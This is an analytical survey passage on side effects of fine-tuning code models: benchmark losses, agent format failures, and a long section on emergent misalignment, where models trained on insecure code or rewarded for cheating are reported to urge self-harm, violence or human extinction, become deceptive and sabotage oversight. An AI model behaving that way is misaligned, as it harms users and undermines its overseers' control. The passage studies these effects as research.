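In *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six public code models, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on 120,000 internal C++ files from Tencent, the company behind WeChat. The models then had to write the next line of a file, given the previous 20 lines. Fine-tuning raised the average exact-match rate from 24.79% to 44.20%.

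Wang and colleagues tested the models on public benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. They report that average pass@1 fell from 44.72% to 33.95% on HumanEval, the set of 164 hand-written Python problems first used to evaluate Codex, and from 62.41% to 55.14% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. These are drops of 10.8 and 7.3 percentage points, or 24.1% and 11.7% in relative terms.

The MBPP figure is unreliable. The results list the same tuned scores for the models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights, on both MBPP and a stricter version, which is almost certainly a copying error. The six listed scores also average 52.67%, not 55.14%. Without those two models, the average falls only from 63.28% to 60.97%, so the true loss on MBPP could be quite small.

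HumanEval losses varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion weights solved 76 problems before fine-tuning and 36 after, while DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion went from 51 to 48. The four Qwen models lost 14.5 percentage points on average and the two DeepSeek models lost 3.4. All six trained on the same files with the same settings, so the loss depends heavily on the starting model. Larger models did not always lose less. The largest Qwen model lost 16.5 points, about twice as much as the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion weights.

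Other abilities declined less. On CruxEval, the average score fell from 36.64% to 34.25% when the model had to predict what a short function returns for a given input, and from 28.71% to 27.15% when it had to find an input that produces a given output. The score for translating C# to Java fell from 45.72 to 45.02, and the score for Java to C# rose from 35.09 to 35.60.

Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning harms code generation much more than reasoning or translation. Their evidence for translation is weak, because they measured it with CodeBLEU, which can give a broken program substantial partial credit, while pass@1 gives it none. The loss might have looked larger if they had also run the translated programs. The benchmarks include no C++, so we can't tell from these results whether the models became worse at C++ from outside the company.

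Wang and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and using keyword search to find five similar pieces of company code, which they put in front of the prompt. Exact match rose to 53.76%, higher than with fine-tuning, but the longer prompts cut generation speed by 78%. Combining search with fine-tuning raised exact match to 57.43%. Search alone can't make a model forget anything because it doesn't change the weights, so a company that needs one model for many kinds of work has good reason to try it first.

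### Coding agents on ordinary coding tasks

For agents, the most direct evidence comes from *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company JetBrains. It compares each of seven public models tuned to resolve software issues with the model it was tuned from. All seven had improved greatly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. The web framework Django accounts for 46% of the issues.

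Shibaev and colleagues therefore built three other tasks from Django itself. A model had to write a method from its description, complete a method given its first half, or repair a broken method using the error output. Each task was tested on 359 methods, and an answer counted as correct if it passed the project's own tests. The models answered directly, without the tools that agents normally use. The researchers also tested the models on LiveCodeBench, with 341 contest-style problems. If fine-tuning on issues had taught general skill, or even knowledge of Django, it should have helped on at least the three Django tasks.

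The tuned models did worse than their originals in 18 of 28 comparisons. The table gives the changes in points.

| Tuned model | SWE-bench Verified | Write a method | Complete a method | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE (32B) | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
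| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview (32B) | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |

Shibaev and colleagues summarise this as an absence of transfer, but the results differ by task. Six of the seven models got better at writing methods, and six got worse at completing and repairing them. The models may have got worse at repair, despite having trained to fix bugs, because the format was different. An agent fixes a bug by opening files, editing them with a tool and running tests, whereas this test required the model to return only the corrected method in a single block of code.

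Two models, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B, sometimes ignored this instruction. SWE-agent-LM-7B wrapped its answers in the tags it had learned as an agent, and the test program couldn't read them. When it wrote methods, 113 of its answers went from correct to unreadable. Across all seven models and the three Django tasks, 47.2% of the newly failed answers had a formatting or parsing error. The other 52.8% contained what the researchers regard as real mistakes, such as failed assertions and syntax errors, although bad formatting can also cause syntax errors.

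Without those two models, the average changes are much smaller. Scores rise by 2.6 points in writing methods, fall by 3.7 in completion and 3.6 in repair, and barely change on LiveCodeBench. A score near 50% on 359 examples has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so many of the individual changes could be due to chance. Still, four of the remaining five models got worse at completion and four at repair, so a small real loss is likely.

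Scores also depend heavily on the test format. Shibaev and colleagues asked SWE-agent-LM-7B to write the same Django methods inside the agent framework it had trained with, allowing it ten steps. It solved 24.51%, compared with 5.85% when it had to answer directly. The original model solved 0.0% in the framework and 52.92% without it. Either test alone would give a badly misleading picture of what fine-tuning had done. Ten steps were also too few for SWE-agent-LM-32B, which solved 39.62% of the methods in ten steps and 63.51% in 75, close to the 66.57% it scored without the framework.

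### One repository, three tasks

The public agents differ in their data and training, so Shibaev and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They used LoRA to tune the 7- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on 3,180 Django methods, training a separate model for each of the three tasks at each size. All six models improved on their own task, by 5.3 to 23.1 points, but they got worse in 13 of 18 comparisons on tasks they hadn't trained on.

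The large losses all came from training on completion, in which the model outputs only the rest of a partly written method. The other two tasks, writing methods and repair, require the whole method. After training on completion, the 7B model's score fell from 52.9% to 19.8% in writing methods and from 17.8% to 1.4% in repair. Shibaev and colleagues attribute these low scores to overfitting to the output format. The 32B model gained 2.0 points in writing methods, but its repair score fell from 47.4% to 24.5%.

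Training on writing or repairing methods never lowered the score on another task by more than 5.6 points, and the models tuned for repair improved at writing methods by 2.8 and 5.0 points. So training on a narrow dataset from a single repository does not have to cause heavy losses on other tasks, at least with LoRA. The models tuned for completion trained on the same repository and the same number of examples, but they received different inputs and had to output only part of a method, so the output format may not fully explain their losses.

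### Hardware models that depend on their prompt

A change in the prompt can cause similar failures even when the task stays the same. In *VeriInteresting*, Collini, Hennessee and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on writing Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Four of the models had been fine-tuned for Verilog. The researchers first used each benchmark's own prompt and then four variations. Two variations imposed a fixed structure on input and output, and two asked the model to rewrite the specification before writing the code. One prompt in each pair also included a reasoning step.

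The two VeriThoughts models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, were trained on examples of specifications, reasoning and code. They did well with the ordinary prompt, but on the benchmark built alongside them, the variations lowered their pass@10 scores, which allow ten attempts per problem, by 16.6 to 39.4 points. On a second benchmark, they lost 17.1 to 31.5 points. A general code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, gained 2.3 to 7.6 points from the same variations on the first benchmark.

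The VeriReason models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning, mostly kept or improved their scores. The exception was rewriting the specification without a reasoning step, which lowered the 7B version's score by 38.3 points on the first benchmark and 28.1 on the second.

Collini and colleagues attribute the VeriThoughts models' losses to catastrophic forgetting of the ability to follow instructions. This is plausible, particularly for rewriting a specification, which is a task in ordinary English. Untuned Qwen models of the same two sizes never lost more than 4.0 points with any variation, so fine-tuning probably did make the VeriThoughts models fragile. But Collini and colleagues did not test instruction-following separately, so the models could have lost a narrower ability. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which had no special Verilog training, lost 34.0 points with one structured prompt,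 so such failures don't always come from narrow fine-tuning.

Some failures may also have little to do with Verilog. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini lost about five points when it had to rewrite specifications, because it added an unrequested test program, which caused the evaluation to fail. Once the researchers removed the extra program, its scores were in line with its other results.

### Rewarding programs that pass their tests

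The fine-tuning described so far mostly trains a model to reproduce recorded answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair Python programs with a single-line bug. For each bug, the model wrote six repairs, and each received a reward of 1 if it passed the unit tests and 0 otherwise. Training favoured repairs that scored above the average of the six.

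This was the baseline for the paper's own method. The researchers tested it on five benchmarks outside the training data, using versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after training.

| Benchmark | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (writing programs) | 43.2 → 44.2 | 45.7 → 48.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 42.4 → 49.8 | 45.2 → 52.6 |
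| HumanEval+ (writing functions) | 86.6 → 86.6 | 90.2 → 92.7 |
| CruxEval (predicting what code does) | 85.9 → 64.6 | 89.2 → 91.6 |
| DebugBench (repair) | 67.0 → 75.5 | 75.3 → 78.6 |

Nine of the ten scores stayed level or rose, even though the models had been fine-tuned only to repair single lines. The gains on the first two benchmarks may be partly due to familiarity, since the buggy programs in the training data came from other problems in the same benchmarks. Familiarity can't explain the gains on HumanEval+ or DebugBench.

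The 4B model's loss of 21.3 points on CruxEval is hard to explain, and Zhan and colleagues don't try. The same model scored 90.5%, higher than before training, when it was trained on the same bugs with a reward that also favoured small, necessary edits. A small model might have less room to learn a new skill without damaging an old one, but this result shows that neither size nor the narrow data made the loss inevitable. The loss appears to come from a single training run, and repeating that run would show whether it was due to chance.

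The pass rates also did not show that training on the unit-test reward made the models more likely to change correct programs. Zhan and colleagues gave the models 1,512 correct programs with a prompt that wrongly described them as buggy. After training, the share left unchanged fell from 30.6% to 19.3% for the 4B model and from 36.6% to 30.7% for the 9B model. When the prompt allowed the model to return the program unchanged, the original 4B model did so for 68.3% of programs and the trained one for 51.4%.

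Every program in the training data had a bug, so the models saw no examples of leaving a program unchanged. This resembles the missing `else` in the first section, except that here the data lacks a decision about whether to edit. Surprisingly, the trained models broke fewer of the correct programs than the originals did, despite making extra edits. The 4B model broke 17.8% after training, compared with 19.3% before, and the 9B model broke 11.4%, compared with 18.7%.

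### Python training that helped with other languages

SWE-HERO, the agent tuned only on Python projects, resolved 44.1% of the issues in SWE-bench Multilingual and 62.2% of the Python issues. It was trained in two stages, and the first, larger stage used recordings of an agent that could not run code. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* reports that a model trained on the second stage alone resolved 30.8% of the multilingual issues and 55.7% of the Python ones.

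More Python training improved results in other languages by 13.3 points but in Python by only 6.5. If each additional Python trajectory pushed out some knowledge of other languages, we would expect those languages to improve less than Python. The model probably learned how to search a repository and make a focused change, and relied on pre-training for its knowledge of each language. Those skills work much the same way in any language.

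The paper gives no multilingual score for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model SWE-HERO started from, so the total gain is unknown, though it is probably large. Shibaev and colleagues list a score of only 7.0% for that model on the Python issues, and it probably doesn't do much better in other languages. But the low starting score is partly due to format, since a model that has never trained as an agent may fail because it can't use the tools. Format can therefore exaggerate the abilities a model gains from fine-tuning as well as those it loses.

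In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that skills learned in one format can also carry over to another after a little extra training. Their model, with 72 billion weights, first learned to resolve issues through a fixed series of steps, such as finding the right file, editing it and writing a test. With one proposed fix per issue, it resolved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified. After further fine-tuning on 5,000 agent trajectories, it resolved 48.6% as an agent that chose its own steps.

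Yang and colleagues conclude that training on the fixed steps taught the model skills that carry over to agents. The transfer may be less distant than it sounds, because the model had seen something like the agent format well before it was trained on the 5,000 trajectories. An earlier stage of training used about 150 billion tokens, and just over half of them came from synthetic examples of reasoning and agent-like interaction, repeated four times.

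### What separates the costly cases from the cheap ones?

The evidence is strongest for **output format**. The largest losses occurred when a model had learned one form of answer and the test required another, as with SWE-agent-LM-7B, the Django models trained on completion and the VeriThoughts models. The Django experiment is a fairly clean comparison because the task changed while the repository and the number of examples stayed the same, although the inputs changed along with the form of the answer. A developer who measures the side effects of fine-tuning should read some of the failed answers before concluding that the model has lost the underlying ability.

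**Model size** predicts these losses less reliably. SWE-agent-LM-32B kept to the required format where the 7B version did not, and the 9B model in PreciseCoder avoided the loss seen in the related 4B model. But among the Qwen models at Tencent, the largest lost more on HumanEval than two of the smaller ones, and doubling the size of VeriThoughts did not make it robust to new prompts. In the Django experiment, the 32B models lost 2.6 to 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench, while the 7B models lost at most 0.3. A small loss in a weak model may only mean that it had little ability to lose.

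**Training method** seems to matter, though no experiment here isolates it. DeepSWE-Preview, which was trained by reinforcement learning, is the only one of the seven agents that improved on more tests than it got worse on. The VeriReason models handled new prompts better than the VeriThoughts models, and the unit-test reward improved most of the other scores in PreciseCoder. However, DeepSWE-Preview was tuned from Qwen3-32B and the other six agents from Qwen2.5-Coder, and the two families of Verilog models were also trained on different data. Reinforcement learning can also cause large losses, such as 21.3 points on CruxEval and 38.3 on rewritten specifications.

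**Breadth of data** is the hardest factor to judge. Tencent's 120,000 files came from one department's codebase, and training on them reduced general ability. SWE-HERO's tasks came from a collection of more than 3,500 repositories, and additional training on them improved its performance in languages it had never trained on. But breadth is only one of the differences, because Tencent's models learned to continue raw C++ files, while SWE-HERO learned to resolve issues step by step. The first stage of SWE-HERO also increased both the amount and the variety of data. Separating the effects of amount and variety would require fine-tuning the same model on equal numbers of examples, from one repository in one run and from thousands in another, and testing both versions on the same outside tasks.

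## Can fine-tuning on code change behaviour that has nothing to do with code?

Fine-tuning on code can also change how a model answers questions about health, money or politics. The clearest case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful examples of one narrow kind starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training, which would make this a kind of forgetting. The main rival explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful character the model could already portray.

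### Six thousand insecure programs

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and a later version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security hole the user had not asked for. For example, a database query might paste in whatever a visitor types, which lets an attacker insert commands.

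The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. In some answers, the models told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

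Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish did not count. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% is the better guide to how far the behaviour spreads, although the 48 questions were also likely to bring out misaligned answers.

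### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of secure code, and these models did not become broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on thousands of Python answers is therefore not enough on its own to cause the effect. But the secure and insecure datasets share less than 5% of their requests, so the requests might have contributed to the difference. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, controlled for this in GPT-4o by generating both correct and insecure answers to the original requests. Only fine-tuning on the insecure answers caused misalignment.

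The other control kept the vulnerable code but changed the request, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the vulnerable code alone can't be the cause. The effect apparently depends on what the answer implies about the assistant. An assistant that gives flawed code to a teacher who wants it is being helpful, unlike one that gives it to someone who needs a working program.

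The result of this second control did not replicate in a smaller model. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same two datasets and collected 400 answers to the eight questions from each run. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. At this scale, the teaching version caused no less misalignment, though the rates are low and a different judge scored the answers.

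### How large is the effect in current models?

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, on 13 harmful datasets. One dataset was the original insecure code, and most of the others contained bad advice or wrong answers. For 12 of the 13, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 questions, leaving out any on the subject of the fine-tuning data. If a model misbehaves at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, the shift is

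shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The division makes increases from a high starting rate look large. Gemma-4-31B already gave deceptive answers to about 70% of the deception questions, and an average rise of 12 points gave it a shift of 0.425.

The table shows each model's average over the 13 harmful datasets.

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Discrimination | Change in refusals (points) |
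|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.698 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.333 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.245 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.207 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.224 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.170 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.014 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.0 |

The average shift was about 0.23 for the harmful datasets and −0.02 for the controls, so the harmful answers caused the change, not fine-tuning itself. The shift varied greatly between models, and model size does not explain the differences. The two newest models changed least, but Qwen3.8-27B's result may not mean that it is robust, because it has an unusual design and the LoRA fine-tuning left important parts of most of its layers untouched. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one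 training run.

Insecure code had one of the weakest effects. On the original eight questions, the models trained on it gave misaligned answers at an average rate of 0.00, compared with 0.18 for bad financial advice and 0.17 for data that taught models to flatter the user. But those questions missed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. The discrimination questions describe two people without saying which of them, for example, did something wrong, so the right answer is that one can't tell. After training on insecure code, the models more often picked someone by stereotype.

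Lost ability is an unlikely reason, since scores on general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions fell by only 0.4 to 2.6 points. A more plausible reason is that a model trained to respond with code may be less inclined to explain that a question has no answer, which would not be malice. A matched control would help settle this, but insecure code is the only dataset that lacks one.

Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code caused less misalignment than fine-tuning it on bad advice. They suspect this is partly because of how they generated the data, and partly because the model trained on insecure code tended to answer unrelated questions with code, which their grader did not count as misaligned. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned wanting control or violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful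 advice.

### Does fine-tuning wear away safety training?

Giordani argued in July 2025 that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the training that taught the model not to produce harmful text. On this account, the model could already produce such text after pre-training, so fine-tuning adds no new behaviour. If so, the fine-tuned model should resemble the model before it was trained to be a safe assistant.

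To test this, Giordani compared the pre-trained, instruction-tuned and insecure versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In one test, the pre-trained and insecure versions gave similarly high probabilities to an answer in which the assistant wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The instruction-tuned version gave that answer a much lower probability. After the words "I wish I could", the instruction-tuned version strongly favoured continuations such as "help", while the other two spread their probability more widely, including over "control" and "erase". The insecure version's resemblance to the pre-trained one fits the erosion account, but a model that had taken on a harmful character would also find such sentences more probable.

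Giordani also compared the gradients (the directions in which training would push the weights) for the insecure examples and the teaching versions. The gradients were often unrelated or opposed, even though the code was identical. The method may have caused part of this, because Giordani subtracted the mean from the gradients before comparing them. If two equally large groups have average gradients a and b, subtracting their joint mean leaves averages of (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, which point in opposite directions however similar a and b were.

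Nadaf measured the effect of the first training step without that subtraction. A step on either dataset made harmful answers more probable relative to harmless ones, and the effect was only about 7% larger for the insecure data. A step on ordinary chat data had a larger effect in the same direction than either. Giordani says the gradient comparison does not prove erosion.

A more direct test is to fine-tune a model that never had safety training. Wang and colleagues did this with a version of GPT-4o trained to answer every request. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on their measure of misalignment because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it did not behave badly in general. After fine-tuning on the harmful datasets, it was about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o was after the same fine-tuning.

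This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the erosion account, because the model had no safety training to lose. But it had learned to act as a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning could have eroded that. Safety training also offered some protection when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers. The version without safety training became more misaligned than the version with it.

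The refusal rates in the table also don't fit well with a general loss of safety training. They fell by at most 6.3 points, and rose in both Gemma-3 models, while deception increased sharply. But the rates include many questions that no model would be expected to refuse, so refusals of dangerous requests could have changed more than the rates show.

### Does it strengthen a character the model already had?

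A model's pre-training text is by and about many kinds of people, including malicious ones, and the model learns to write as they would. According to Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens the model's tendency to write as a malicious person, because that tendency makes the harmful answers more probable and so lowers the loss. The tendency then affects the model's answers on every subject.

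They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pre-training data, found the features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning, and tested each by adding it to the original model's activity. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

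A model trained with reinforcement learning also became broadly misaligned when it was rewarded for bad answers, even though it had no harmful text to imitate. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

Nadaf tried to show that the character exists before the harmful fine-tuning and is necessary for its effect. The model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, read the same text twice. One prompt attributed the text to "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", and the other to a careful and helpful writer. Because the text was identical, the difference in internal activity reflected only who the model was told had written it. Nadaf summarised these differences as up to four directions in each of three layers, and removed them throughout fine-tuning:

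h ← h − QQᵀh.

Here h is the network's internal representation of a token, and the columns of Q are the directions. The operation deletes the part of h that lies along them. Nadaf switched the operation off before testing, so the test measured what the weights had learned without those directions. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

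Nadaf also added the main direction to the model without fine-tuning. As the direction's strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 45.4%, while a random direction of the same strength had no effect. This result is less surprising, since the direction came from telling the model that the writer was harmful.

The removal result has three limits. The fine-tuning data were risky financial advice, so the experiment doesn't show that insecure code works the same way. The removal also cut the share of reckless answers to financial questions, the behaviour the data taught, from 90.2% to 0.0%, so the model may simply have been unable to learn to play a bad adviser. Finally, Nadaf took the directions from an instruction-tuned model, so they may have arisen after pre-training.

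In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such features in pre-training text. They searched a million web documents for those most closely linked to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from these documents reliably caused misalignment, while fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not. A model may adopt the harmful character only if the training data puts that character in the assistant's role.

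Vetter and colleagues also found that harmful fine-tuning weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, so erosion and a strengthened character can occur together. The evidence favours the strengthened character as the main cause, because a model without safety training showed the same effect. However, most of the detailed experiments used bad advice rather than code.

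Whichever explanation is right, training on insecure code seems to suppress the model's earlier good behaviour rather than erase it. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut misalignment to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. Health advice does not teach a model how to answer questions about ruling the world, so the model must have kept its earlier behaviour in some form.

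### What about ordinary code?

Researchers chose these datasets because they were harmful, and every answer in the original dataset contained a vulnerability. A company's code has some vulnerabilities, but presumably in far fewer examples. When Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure answers, a dataset that was 75% insecure caused mild misalignment. At 5%, the models scored 0% for misalignment, although the toxic-persona feature had already become more active. So the original experiment gives little reason to expect harmful answers from a model fine-tuned on ordinary code.

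Ministral-3-14B was the one exception in the tests by Domingues and colleagues. Its average shift after fine-tuning on secure code was 0.275, while no other control model exceeded 0.090. Domingues and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on code in general may have caused part of the change. Ministral alone can't explain the average discrimination shift of 0.18 after fine-tuning on insecure code, because a shift can't exceed 1, so one model in eight can add at most 0.125 to the average. A second training run would show whether Ministral's large shift on secure code was due to chance.

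Training that rewards cheating is a more realistic danger for coding models. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning that led models to cheat on real coding problems. These models scored 0% for misalignment on the main test, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model easier to prompt into giving harmful answers, which is different from making it volunteer them. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ranked 939,343 ordinary training examples by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers. Removing the top 20% before training reduced the success rate of an automated attack on the models' safeguards by up to 22%. The removed examples included plain coding tasks, arithmetic stories and failed attempts to use tools, so the experiment does not show how much the coding tasks contributed.

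## How does fine-tuning alter what pre-training stored?

A little further fine-tuning restored the misaligned GPT-4o's earlier behaviour, but test scores can't show where or how the model had stored it. To find out, researchers examine which weights fine-tuning changes and how it alters the network's internal representation of an input.

### When the output layer and the features change together

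The layers below a network's output layer turn an input into a list of numbers called features, which the output layer combines into an answer. Pre-training produces useful features, but a new task, such as labelling functions as vulnerable or safe, often needs a new output layer, whose weights start out random or zero. Full fine-tuning then trains this new layer and the layers below it at the same time.

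Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed that this can do harm even if the features were perfect to begin with. A model with two inputs, one feature and one output weight is enough to show why:

prediction = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂).

Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂. Pre-training has produced the ideal feature, b₁ = b₂ = 1, and v starts at 0. Every fine-tuning input is (1, 0), so the data don't show how the answer depends on x₂.

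If training can change only v, v rises to 1. The model then gives the right answer on both the training input and the unseen input (0, 1).

If all the weights can change, b₁ rises together with v. With a squared error and very small gradient steps, their rates of change are proportional to

dv/dt = b₁(1 − vb₁) and db₁/dt = v(1 − vb₁).

Therefore, b₁² − v² never changes. It starts at 1, and training ends when vb₁ = 1, which gives v ≈ 0.786 and b₁ ≈ 1.272. Because x₂ is always 0 in training, the gradient for b₂ is 0 and b₂ stays at 1. The model fits its training data perfectly but predicts 0.786 on (0, 1), where the right answer is 1.

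Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Fine-tuning did not change b₂, so the model retains what pre-training stored about x₂. But fine-tuning did change the feature for the other input, and v now suits that change. No single value of v can be right for both inputs.

The remedy is to train the output layer first and then the whole network. In the example, the first stage brings v to 1. The error is then zero, so the second stage changes nothing and the model stays correct on (0, 1).

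Full fine-tuning can be better when the pre-trained features are poor. If pre-training had given b₁ = 0.7 and b₂ = 1, training only v would raise v to 1.43, and the prediction on (0, 1) would be too high by 0.43. Training everything would give a prediction of 0.89, which is too low by 0.11.

### What the theorem assumes

The general theorem concerns models of the form vᵀBx, where the matrix B turns d inputs into k features. It assumes a squared error, infinitely small training steps and an output layer that starts at zero or at random. The pre-trained features must lie within a distance ε of the ideal ones. The training inputs must span only m of the d dimensions, with m < d − k, while the shifted inputs vary in all of them. Finally, every combination of the features must depend partly on directions that the training inputs leave out. Under these conditions, the error on shifted inputs satisfies

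√error ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ].

Here σ is the smallest variance of the shifted inputs in any direction, and θ is the largest angle between the space of the features and the space of the missing directions. The vector w holds the true weights, and φ measures how far the initial output layer is from the ideal one. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't avoid the harm.

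However, the guaranteed error can be tiny. With 100 features, σ and ‖w‖ equal to 1, and an output layer that starts at zero, the right-hand side is at most 0.025 − ε, so the theorem guarantees nothing if the pre-trained features are off by more than 0.025. It therefore proves that full fine-tuning can spoil nearly perfect features, but experiments are needed to show how much this matters in real networks.

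### The evidence from images

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on image classification, with ten pairs of familiar and shifted test data. In one, the models trained on sketches and then classified photographs, clip art and paintings. In another, they trained on satellite images of North America and then classified images of Africa and Europe. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Familiar images | Shifted images |
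|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Output layer first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Training only the output layer did better than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were test sets built to resemble the training data closely. On the sketches, training only the output layer scored 79.7%, against 55.5% for full fine-tuning. That gap accounts for about a third of the total advantage, and without it the average advantage on shifted images falls from 6.9 points to about 5. In the sketch experiment, training only the output layer also did better on familiar images, possibly because the training set was small.

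Other checks support the theory. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted data to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the output layer alone. With weaker pre-trained features, full fine-tuning did better on a test of animal pictures, scoring 71% compared with 66% for the output layer alone.

The direct measurement of distortion is less convincing. In the linear model, the features of an input unrelated to the training data don't move at all. In the real network that classified animals, the features of familiar images moved by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167, nearly as much. Training the output layer first cut both distances to about 0.001, so it keeps the features close to their pre-trained state. But the harm in a deep network may not come mainly from the features of familiar and shifted inputs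 moving by different amounts.

### Does distortion affect models that write code?

The theory applies most directly to an encoder with a new output layer or decoder. But a decoder that writes code usually keeps its pre-trained output layer. Boglioni and colleagues point out that results from studies that reuse this layer are not directly comparable with those of Kumar and colleagues.

A formula in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) helps to show what difference the starting layer makes. For a small training step, the features φ of any input x change by

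Δφ(x) = η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ.

The sum runs over the training examples, η is the learning rate, and Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly a step on example xᵢ affects the features of x. V₀ is the initial output layer, and δᵢ is the model's error on xᵢ. A good initial output layer makes these errors small, so the features change little.

A pre-trained decoder already predicts many of the tokens in ordinary code, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names. Its errors on those tokens are small when fine-tuning starts, so distortion should be milder than in a classifier with a random output layer. It could still be substantial when the required answers are unlike anything in pre-training. None of these experiments measured distortion in a code generator, so its size there is unknown.

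### Tokens that the data never contain

Reusing the output layer creates a different problem. The layer holds one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's output embedding. To score token t, the model multiplies that row, wₜ, by its internal representation h of the text so far. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score zₜ is

∂L/∂zₜ = pₜ − 1 if t is the correct next token, and pₜ − 0 otherwise.

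Training raises a token's score where the token is correct and lowers it elsewhere, and over many examples the two effects balance. If a token never occurs in the fine-tuning data, like the missing `else` in the first section, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score is positive at every position, so each update lowers the score. The gradient shrinks as the token's probability falls, but it never becomes negative.

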